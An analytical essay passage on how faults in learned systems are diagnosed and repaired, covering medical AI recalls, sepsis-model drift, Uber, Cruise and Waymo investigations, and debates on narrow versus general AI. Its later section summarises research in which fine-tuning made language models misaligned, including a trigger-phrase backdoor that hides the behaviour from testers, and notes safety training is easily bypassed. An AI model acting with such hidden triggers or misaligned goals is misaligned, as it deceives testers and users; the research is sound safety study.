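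Even the share due to software depends on who classifies the recalls. Lin and colleagues attributed 75% to software issues. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, used the root causes listed in the FDA's database and attributed 46% of 162 recalls to software. Most of these were in the category "software design", which could include a badly trained network or an ordinary programming error. In another 23% of the recalls, the manufacturer was still investigating the cause. Chen and colleagues note that the public databases also lack detail on how a model's performance changes in use.

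Reports of harm are equally hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 of the 691 devices they studied, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many patients the devices served. The recall counts also leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so if a company finds that its model misses a kind of fracture and releases a better version as an ordinary update, the fault may never appear in the data.

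### Models that become less accurate in use

A model with fixed weights can perform worse because its surroundings change. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes, from concept drift, in which the relation between a patient's characteristics and the outcome changes. Covariate shift occurs if a hospital starts admitting older patients, and concept drift occurs if a new drug makes a high fever less dangerous.

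Alerts from the first Epic model rose abruptly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of sepsis model alerts in 24 US hospitals* (2021) compared the three weeks before the hospitals cancelled elective surgery with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. The counts show how much extra work the model created, but not how much its accuracy fell, because many of the new patients were seriously ill.

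A model's performance can also decline gradually, and its AUC may not show it. In a 2017 study of calibration drift, Davis, Lasko and colleagues built models of acute kidney injury from the records of US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance for nine years. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk go on to have the injury. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk. If a model doubled every patient's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change, but a hospital that treated everyone above a fixed risk would treat too many people.

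Not every model decays quickly. Dutta and colleagues calculated the new Epic model's accuracy for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, but less than six months is too short to rule out slower change.

Monitoring is difficult partly because a useful model changes the data used to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the alert counts as a false alarm. Retraining on such records could lead a model to rate similar patients as low risk, much as intensive care made asthma look protective.

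US rules for medical devices cover planned updates more fully than the detection of declining performance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests for checking each one, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain an X-ray model on images from a new scanner and release the result only if it passes the agreed tests. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans at the end of 2024, but TechTarget points out that the recommendations are not binding.

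Such a plan removes a reason to leave a fault in place, because correcting it no longer requires months of review. But plans are optional, and having one does not ensure that anyone notices when performance decays. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The tests agreed in the plan also need to count negative flips, because a pass mark based on average accuracy would miss them.

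### Faults that led companies to withdraw a system or a label

Companies sometimes decide against repairing a model. According to an October 2018 Reuters report that relied on people familiar with the project, Amazon began building a program in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of applications, most of which came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the program was not rating candidates for technical jobs fairly. The program marked down applications containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those from graduates of two women's colleges.

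Amazon's engineers edited the models to ignore these terms. The models could still have sorted candidates by sex in other ways, because many features of an application correlate with sex. For example, the program favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often in men's applications. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

There is limited evidence that the bias in Amazon's recruiting program could not be removed, although the case is often told that way. According to Reuters, the program also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random, which gave Amazon another reason to abandon it. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. No outsider has tested the models. The account does show that the engineers could diagnose and suppress individual symptoms, as KataGo's developers did with known attacks,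 without being confident that they had dealt with the whole class of failures.

In 2015 a software engineer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by their content, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the service from using the label. When Wired tested the service in January 2018, searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, even though Wired had uploaded photographs of these animals.

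The block was still in place in May 2023, when the New York Times ran the most recent widely reported test. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos in the newspaper's pictures but no gorillas. Two former employees told the Times that the original training collection had contained too few photographs of Black people. Google therefore had a plausible diagnosis and an obvious repair to try, which was to add more of those photographs. A spokesman said that the benefit of the labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

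This does not prove that the fault could not be fixed, since Google has not published the results of any attempt. But it would have been hard to show that a fix had worked. Suppose that engineers retrained the model and then found no such error in 10 million varied photographs of people. By the reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about three in 10 million. A service that labelled a billion photographs of people could still make up to 300 of these mistakes. Blocking the label prevents all of them with a rule that anyone can check, like the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The network itself may still confuse people with gorillas, and users who photograph gorillas at a zoo cannot find their pictures by searching for the word.

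## Investigations of driverless and driver-assistance cars

Unlike recall records for medical devices, investigations of driverless cars often reveal whether a fault lay in the learned part, because the cars record what their sensors detected and how the software responded, and US law lets federal investigators demand those records. Two agencies conduct most of these investigations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which for driverless cars are usually software updates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them.

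### What investigators can see

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about cars that had passed stopped school buses, illustrates these powers. For each incident, the agency asked for video covering at least 30 seconds before and after the possible violation. Alongside the video, Waymo had to show the path its software had planned and the paths it had predicted for other road users, and briefly explain the decision. If this did not make the car's behaviour understandable, Waymo had to add further views of what the software had perceived or planned. A company that fails to answer risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

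Such records exist because many driverless cars divide the task into stages. One stage locates and classifies objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's path. Each stage passes on results that a person can read, such as "bicycle, moving left", even if an opaque network produced them. Investigators can therefore often find the stage where an error arose without knowing why the network made it. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering would give them fewer intermediate results to examine.

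The letter also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate. Even a count of failures depends on who collects it. For 2024, the city of Austin recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car, while The Texas Tribune (2026) counted "fewer than two dozen" in federal figures.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

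On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. A car braking hard from that speed can stop in about 30 metres. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated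 her as standing still or travelling along the lane she was in, and did not detect that she was in the car's path and a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then, the car did not brake. To avoid sudden stops for false alarms, Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking, during which the software could check the hazard or the employee could take over. The employee had been looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that it would not interfere with the test software.

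The unstable classification was an error in perception, which in such cars relies heavily on learned models. But a car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it as a bicycle or a pedestrian. The error became dangerous because of design choices about what to do when the classification changed and how soon to brake. The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors.

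Uber removed the delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When its engineers ran the new software on the data from the crash, it began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the repair works for that crash, but it doesn't show how the car would respond to other people crossing in other places. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, before the repaired software had driven enough miles to show this.

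### A driverless car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent, in an investigation commissioned by Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact and stay where it was after a frontal one. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, but the software applied that response to a frontal collision and had no way to recognise that a person was under the car.

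Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put in similar circumstances. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so the company could easily have tested for much longer without seeing the fault.

The case also shows how much investigators depend on the company for information. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the repaired cars had been tested in driverless passenger service.

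### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for such a bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove around it. The car passed in front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and then along its other side, past the stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

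Waymo gave its explanation in a 10 December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A 20 August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

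The rule about priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this problem. The new release therefore produced negative flips, mishandling some encounters that earlier versions had handled correctly. The changed method was probably learned, since Waymo has published research on learned prediction models, but the filing does not specify. The remedy was to stop the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Like the rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, this can work even if the underlying estimate is still sometimes wrong.

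Waymo's engineers found the fault quickly, in October, while investigating a rise in the number of school buses the cars passed. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its usual schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall came three weeks later. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

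The diagnosis may have been incomplete. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the Austin school district alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that Waymo's explanation covers only cars that were stopping or had stopped, while many of the cars on video never visibly slowed. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said that some cars did not stop at all.

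*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that the city's schools had counted six violations since May, which was three months before the release that Waymo blamed. If any of the six happened before that release, it must have had a different cause. Waymo may have correctly explained some of the violations but not yet found the causes of others. Its November update did include other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

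Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to "end-to-end" learning, in which one trained system handles the whole task, and that this makes rare cases harder to fix. Waymo attributes the fault to a change in one stage and a conflict with an existing feature, which does not support his explanation. But if he is right that Waymo's account is incomplete, it cannot rule out his explanation either.

### Violations after the update

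Austin ISD's lawyers told Waymo on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had come after 5 November, the day Waymo wrote to assure them that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when school buses were running, and Waymo declined. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software, and the five violations do not prove that the update failed.

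Violations continued after that date. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. The apparent purpose, according to the Texas Tribune, was to collect data to help the cars recognise the buses' signals. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24.

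Before 20 November, the district recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week. The next five occurred over about eight weeks, but that period included school holidays, so the rate on school days may not have fallen much at first. By 9 March, the Tribune put the number of tickets at 25. Tickets are not quite the same as violations, but the figures suggest that violations had become much rarer.

One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students in Austin. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also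 passed the bus.

The car stopped correctly, but a worker then wrongly answered that the bus's signals were off. The worker could make this mistake only because the software had referred to a person a question it could not resolve itself, as it had during the San Francisco power cut three weeks earlier. The November update changed how a car should respond to a bus with active signals, so it does not help when the software has just received an answer that the signals are off. Waymo could reduce such errors by improving signal recognition, training its staff better, or keeping the car stationary whenever there is doubt. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March.

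In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The total number of incidents is concealed in the public version of the agency's document, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

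Without the total, it is hard to judge how much the update helped. Suppose there were 20 violations in the 10 school weeks before the update and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the violations came after the update, although the weekly rate had halved. If Waymo also had more cars on the road in the second period, the rate per encounter would have fallen by more than half. Such an update would have helped without fully correcting the fault.

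Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. Still, several months of school without a citation would be a real change from the previous autumn, and would suggest that Waymo eventually made the problem rare, even though the first update did not.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo had a similar experience with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

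Waymo told NHTSA that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. Correcting the first fault means changing the software's priorities, while correcting the second means improving its ability to recognise construction zones. Waymo's remedy addressed both, and also made the cars slow down when the software detects a possible construction zone. All the company's driverless cars had this remedy by 29 June.

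In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because of a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and announced another recall, for cars that enter a closed lane and keep going. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported on 20 November that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The company said nobody had reported collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It described the circumstances as unusual, so the new fault may differ from the one it repaired in June, though in both cases the cars drove where they should not.

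Keeping the cars off freeways is much more certain to work than either software repair, because a car that never uses the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo had also begun with a restriction when one of its cars drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April. The company told NHTSA that all 3,791 affected vehicles had received an interim remedy of operational changes rather than a new model. Such restrictions apply Brooks's advice to put a system in a box, but only after the failure. They also mean that the service covers fewer roads or runs in fewer weather conditions, which is presumably why companies keep trying to repair the software.

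### Tesla's Autopilot and its drivers

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars on the grounds that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update was meant to keep drivers more engaged and show them more clearly whether Autopilot was on.

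Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into that remedy. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes since the update, and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars also raised concerns. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and drivers could easily reverse it.

The recall concerned how drivers use Autopilot, not how well it recognises other vehicles or keeps to its lane, so the query does not show that Tesla could not repair its learned models. The 20 crashes among two million cars also do not show whether the update reduced the crash rate, since that would require knowing how far the cars had travelled with Autopilot on before and after the update.

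The recall is still relevant because Tesla relies on drivers to catch the system's mistakes. Supervision is tiring when the system usually works, and the driver may have only a second or two to respond when it fails. Uber relied on its employee in the same way. Waymo's remote worker in Novi had an easier task because the software had identified when it needed help, but the worker still gave the wrong answer.

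### The safety record of Waymo's cars

Waymo's overall record is good. The company says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, which is enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries. Showing that they are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death.

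Koopman's stronger objection is that Waymo drove most of those miles with older versions of its software. The school bus fault, for example, appeared with a particular release, after the cars had passed 100 million miles. The record is therefore better evidence of the company's general ability to produce safe software than of how the newest version handles one kind of situation.

The record for school buses is harder to interpret. Koopman estimates that Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and divides the 24 violations by that number to get 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. But a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car does, so it meets more buses, and a fair comparison would use violations per encounter. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that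 the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If there were 2,000 encounters and two violations in a week, the cars would fail in 0.1% of encounters. Human drivers pass Austin's school buses illegally more than 7,000 times a year, but nobody has published how many encounters that represents, so it is impossible to say whether they or Waymo's cars do better.

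Human drivers seem less likely than Waymo's cars to repeat a violation after being caught. Travis Pickford, an Austin school police official, said that about 98% of people who received a ticket in the autumn did not receive a second. "The Waymos were not learning", he told The Texas Tribune. His comparison is a little unfair, because every Waymo car runs much the same software, so the fleet resembles one driver who is on hundreds of roads at once. The shared software also means that once a repair succeeds, Waymo can install it in every car within days.

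Crash investigations also have to judge what a human driver would have done. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, according to its peer-reviewed model. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at that time of day, a question outside the model's scope.

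### How often the first repair held

The table compares the cases that have enough public evidence to assess both the cause and the repair.

| Case | Causes identified | After the first repair |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Unstable classification, lost position history, delayed braking, inattentive employee | New software braked in time in a replay of the crash |
| Cruise, 2023 | Wrong type of collision detected, followed by an instruction to pull over | Cars never resumed driverless passenger service |
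| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Weak safeguards against driver misuse | 20 crashes, then a federal query |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Changed prediction method in conflict with an existing feature; later, a remote worker's mistake | More violations, then a federal query |
| Waymo and freeway construction, 2026 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Seven more cars entered closed lanes within a month |

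Investigators or companies identified at least one cause in all five cases, which is much better than researchers usually do when they look for unknown shortcuts in an image classifier. Logs, readable intermediate results and legal powers all help a great deal. But the diagnoses were not always complete, since Waymo's explanation of the school bus violations did not predict the one on 12 January.

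None of the first repairs in the five cases was shown to have fixed the problem. Uber's and Cruise's were never tested in regular service. In the other three cases, the same kind of failure continued or the regulator questioned the remedy. Waymo has issued other recalls that may have gone better. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software wrongly predicted how the truck would move. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists the recall that followed, along with another for cars that could hit poles.

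In July 2025, NHTSA closed a wider investigation of Waymo's driving that it had opened the year before. Asianet Newsable (2025) reports that the agency cited the company's recalls. The investigation had covered cars that entered construction zones, and the same broad kind of failure reappeared on freeways nine months later. Freeways may have been a new problem for the software, but closing an investigation does not prove that a company has removed a whole class of failure.

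These cases probably make repairs look less successful than they are, because when an unannounced fix works, there is usually no second incident and no public record. Companies fix many faults in routine updates that they never announce, and Waymo decided to fix the school bus fault more than a month before it decided to issue a recall. Some failures also go unrecorded. Austin's school district knows how often Waymo's cars passed its buses because all 519 have cameras, and a district without cameras would have had little to report.

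## What narrow systems show about opaque models in general

People also cite Go programs, sepsis alerts and driverless cars as evidence in a wider argument about AI. Some argue that developers should build narrow systems instead of general ones because narrow systems are controllable. Others see a fault that remains after attempts to fix it as a warning about every opaque model, and still others see it as an ordinary engineering problem.

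### The argument for narrow tools

Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Autonomy here means acting without oversight, generality means breadth of scope, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He wrote in 2025 that only humans combined all three. The argument for narrow tools can be set out like this:

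1. People lose control of an AI system only if it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once.
2. A narrow system is not general.
3. Therefore people can keep control of a narrow system, however good it is at its task.

The conclusion follows, but Aguirre does not fully endorse the word "only". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he counts AlphaGo among the least problematic systems because it is capable but narrow and very controllable. He thinks systems with two of the three properties are riskier and will take major efforts to manage. A driverless car seems to be one, since it acts on its own and has to be highly competent. He also warns that pushing one property very hard tends to increase the others.

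The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), but he includes control in his definition of tool AI, which is AI "that we can control" and that helps people accomplish specific goals. He expects tool AI to reduce road deaths through autonomous driving. By his definition, a driverless car is tool AI only if we can control it, and showing that we can requires evidence about that particular car.

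Aguirre says one might predict a system's scope, behaviour or results, but the argument depends on predicting only its scope and behaviour. KataGo loses games it should win, but it can only place a stone or pass, because the hand-written code around the network accepts only a legal move as output. That limit would hold even if somebody replaced all the weights with random numbers, so it is a strong guarantee that doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

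The same kind of guarantee is worth much less for a car. Its software can only steer, brake and accelerate, but that is enough to kill someone. The computer scientist Alan Bundy gives the more extreme example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 US government proposal to detect Soviet missile launches by satellite and shoot the missiles down with lasers. This had to happen within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start a nuclear war. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for missiles, and people had stepped in each time. A launch detector has a very narrow task, so the first premise is false if losing control includes an accident that nobody has time to stop.

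Aguirre and Tegmark both propose a standard that would deal with such cases. Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees, meaning a probability of failure and "a reason to believe that number". Tegmark's model is the jet engine, which regulators approve only if it fails less than once in a million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million hours without a failure, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. A thousand copies of a system running day and night would need about 125 days, and testers would have to start again after any update that might have changed the failure rate.

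This standard concerns results, which the argument for narrow tools set aside. A developer could meet it for the collision-avoidance networks, at least for properties that a solver can prove, but could not have met it for the first Epic sepsis model, which missed most sepsis cases at Michigan. If governments enforced the standard, it would therefore keep many existing narrow systems off the market as well as general ones.

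Aguirre concedes in a footnote to Keep the Future Human that driving is only nominally a narrow task, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough. This is awkward for his position, since making a tool safer may require making it more general. He suggests a compromise in which a developer spends perhaps half of the computing budget on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks, but the resulting system's safety could no longer rest on narrowness alone. His argument that narrowness makes systems safe works best for closed tasks such as Go or predicting protein shapes, where a system can excel without knowing much about anything else.

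### From a Go program to a language model

The Go experiments suggest a more pessimistic argument:

1. Researchers and developers tried several ways of removing KataGo's weakness, and new attacks beat each of them.
2. The weakness was hard to remove because training had set KataGo's weights, not because KataGo plays only Go.
3. Training also sets the weights of large general models.
4. Therefore nobody should be more confident of removing a weakness from a general model.

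The second step is doubtful. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A language model learns mostly from text written by people, so it would not inherit that problem. The argument would be weak if Go were the only evidence.

Classifiers that learned from photographs or hospital records, without self-play, also had shortcuts, and repairing one shortcut often left another in place. Opacity does not explain all of these failures, because the linear models that predict eye pressure from genes were readable but still unreliable for people from new backgrounds. All of these systems learned from data that did not determine what they should do in every case. The same is true of language models, so the argument carries over to them, although it is more about learning than about opacity.

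Untested inputs are also a bigger problem for general models than for narrow ones. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms. Most of these are nonsense, but an attacker can still send them.

Failure is also harder to define for a general model. Every game of Go has a winner, but the developer of a general model would have to define a good answer for thousands of different tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model that reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam for lawyers. They think the score is remarkably weak evidence of its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised information, and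 real legal work is much harder to mark.

One advantage general models have over KataGo is that people can instruct them in words. An operator can tell a language model to refuse medical questions, but nobody can tell KataGo to count each liberty once. Such instructions can fail, though. Narayanan and Kapoor call attempts to make models refuse misuse "extremely brittle", partly because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal a password. Aguirre also says that people can get around current safety training with modest effort.

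Language models also have the advantage of far more varied training data than the agent in the coin game, which itself did better when its training was more varied. But variety helps only with cases that resemble something in the data. KataGo, for example, stayed vulnerable to new rings after its developers had added many earlier ones to its training data.

Narrow and general systems also differ greatly in scale. *Keep the Future Human* says that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, used a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Experiments on small models cannot settle what happens after that much more training. But the Go results refute the assumption that a system with superhuman average performance must also be hard to beat in the worst case. A developer who claims worst-case robustness for a general model needs evidence from that model.

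### When narrow training changes a general model

The argument from narrow to general models may even be too optimistic, because retraining a general model can go wrong in more ways. Aguirre rejects the label "narrow" for language models because predicting text well requires many different abilities, though some people use it because the training task is just to predict words. Further training on a single task can disturb the model's other abilities or change how it uses them.

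Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and an assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they endorsed harming or dominating people or gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

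The control experiments help explain the cause. Models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on the insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the assistant also had to seem to be deceiving the user. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have passed the model.

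Later studies found the effect in other settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a pattern of activity inside the network largely controlled the behaviour. The researchers associated this pattern with toxic characters in the training text. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples made the model behave normally again.

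This kind of side effect doesn't occur in narrow models. Retraining a bird classifier can make it misjudge more birds, but it can't make the classifier recommend poison, because its only outputs are "waterbird" and "landbird". A developer who changes one skill in a general model has to test many unrelated ones too. Still, the OpenAI result is more encouraging than the Go experiments, because the researchers found a likely cause and a repair that took little effort. But they knew which fault to look for, and the version with the trigger phrase shows how much harder a fault could be to find when someone has hidden it.

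### The argument that these are ordinary engineering faults

A more relaxed view of the same record goes as follows:

1. Narrow systems fail because they are incompetent in unfamiliar cases, or because people designed, tested or supervised them badly.
2. Ordinary software fails for the same reasons, and society copes with it through testing, regulation and lawsuits.
3. Therefore the failures of narrow systems are no evidence that AI threatens humanity's existence, and familiar methods will be enough to manage AI.

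Bundy argued in 2017 that AI systems tend to be expert in very narrow areas and useless elsewhere, and that the real danger comes from people who credit them with too much intelligence. A person who beats everyone at Go is probably clever in other ways, so people may wrongly assume the same of a program that does. They may then trust a medical program to diagnose a disease it was never built to recognise. Bundy therefore wanted designers to build systems that detect when a case is beyond their abilities and warn the user, much as Waymo's cars refer a confusing signal to a remote worker.

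Bundy's diagnosis fits most of the failures in hospitals and on roads. It fits the coin experiment less well, because that agent ran competently to the wrong place. The agent was harmless, but it shows that a learned system can remain capable while pursuing the wrong goal, which is the kind of failure that worries people about powerful AI. Bundy also expected many specialised machines rather than general-purpose ones. Companies have since built general-purpose models that millions of people use, so his argument now covers a smaller share of AI than it did.

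In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* (2024), Konstantine Arkoudas says that errors in conventional software have caused havoc on a scale that "dwarfs any damage caused by AI technology", yet attract far less attention. AI differs from that software because it learns from data, but he thinks this difference alone doesn't justify stricter rules. He argues that regulators should start from a specific harm in a specific field, as aviation and nuclear regulators already do with software.

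Comparing total damage is less informative than it seems, because conventional software does far more work than AI. If it did 1,000 times as much work and caused 100 times as much damage, it would cause a tenth as much damage for the same amount of work. Arkoudas does not give a rate of damage per amount of work. His advice about regulation is easier to support. Road-safety agencies, which already knew how to investigate crashes and had the power to demand records, learned more about Waymo's faults than other agencies did.

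Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case for the second half of the conclusion. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. Their methods include auditing a system before use, monitoring it afterwards, giving it access only to what its task requires, and adding fail-safes that put it into a safe state when something goes wrong. They also argue that companies have an incentive to use such methods. Of the four driverless-car companies they compare, Waymo had the best safety record and was the most successful, while Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit and Cruise was about to close. Four companies are too few to establish the pattern, but losing its permit clearly contributed to Cruise's decline.

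They acknowledge that this incentive depends on people being able to trace harm to a product. The link is usually obvious when a car hits someone, but researchers still dispute what harm social media companies' algorithms do by choosing what people read, and regulators have been slow to act. By this reasoning, the sepsis model is more like social media than a car. Hospitals used it for about three years before Wong and colleagues published their validation, because a patient whose sepsis the model misses looks much like any other patient with sepsis.

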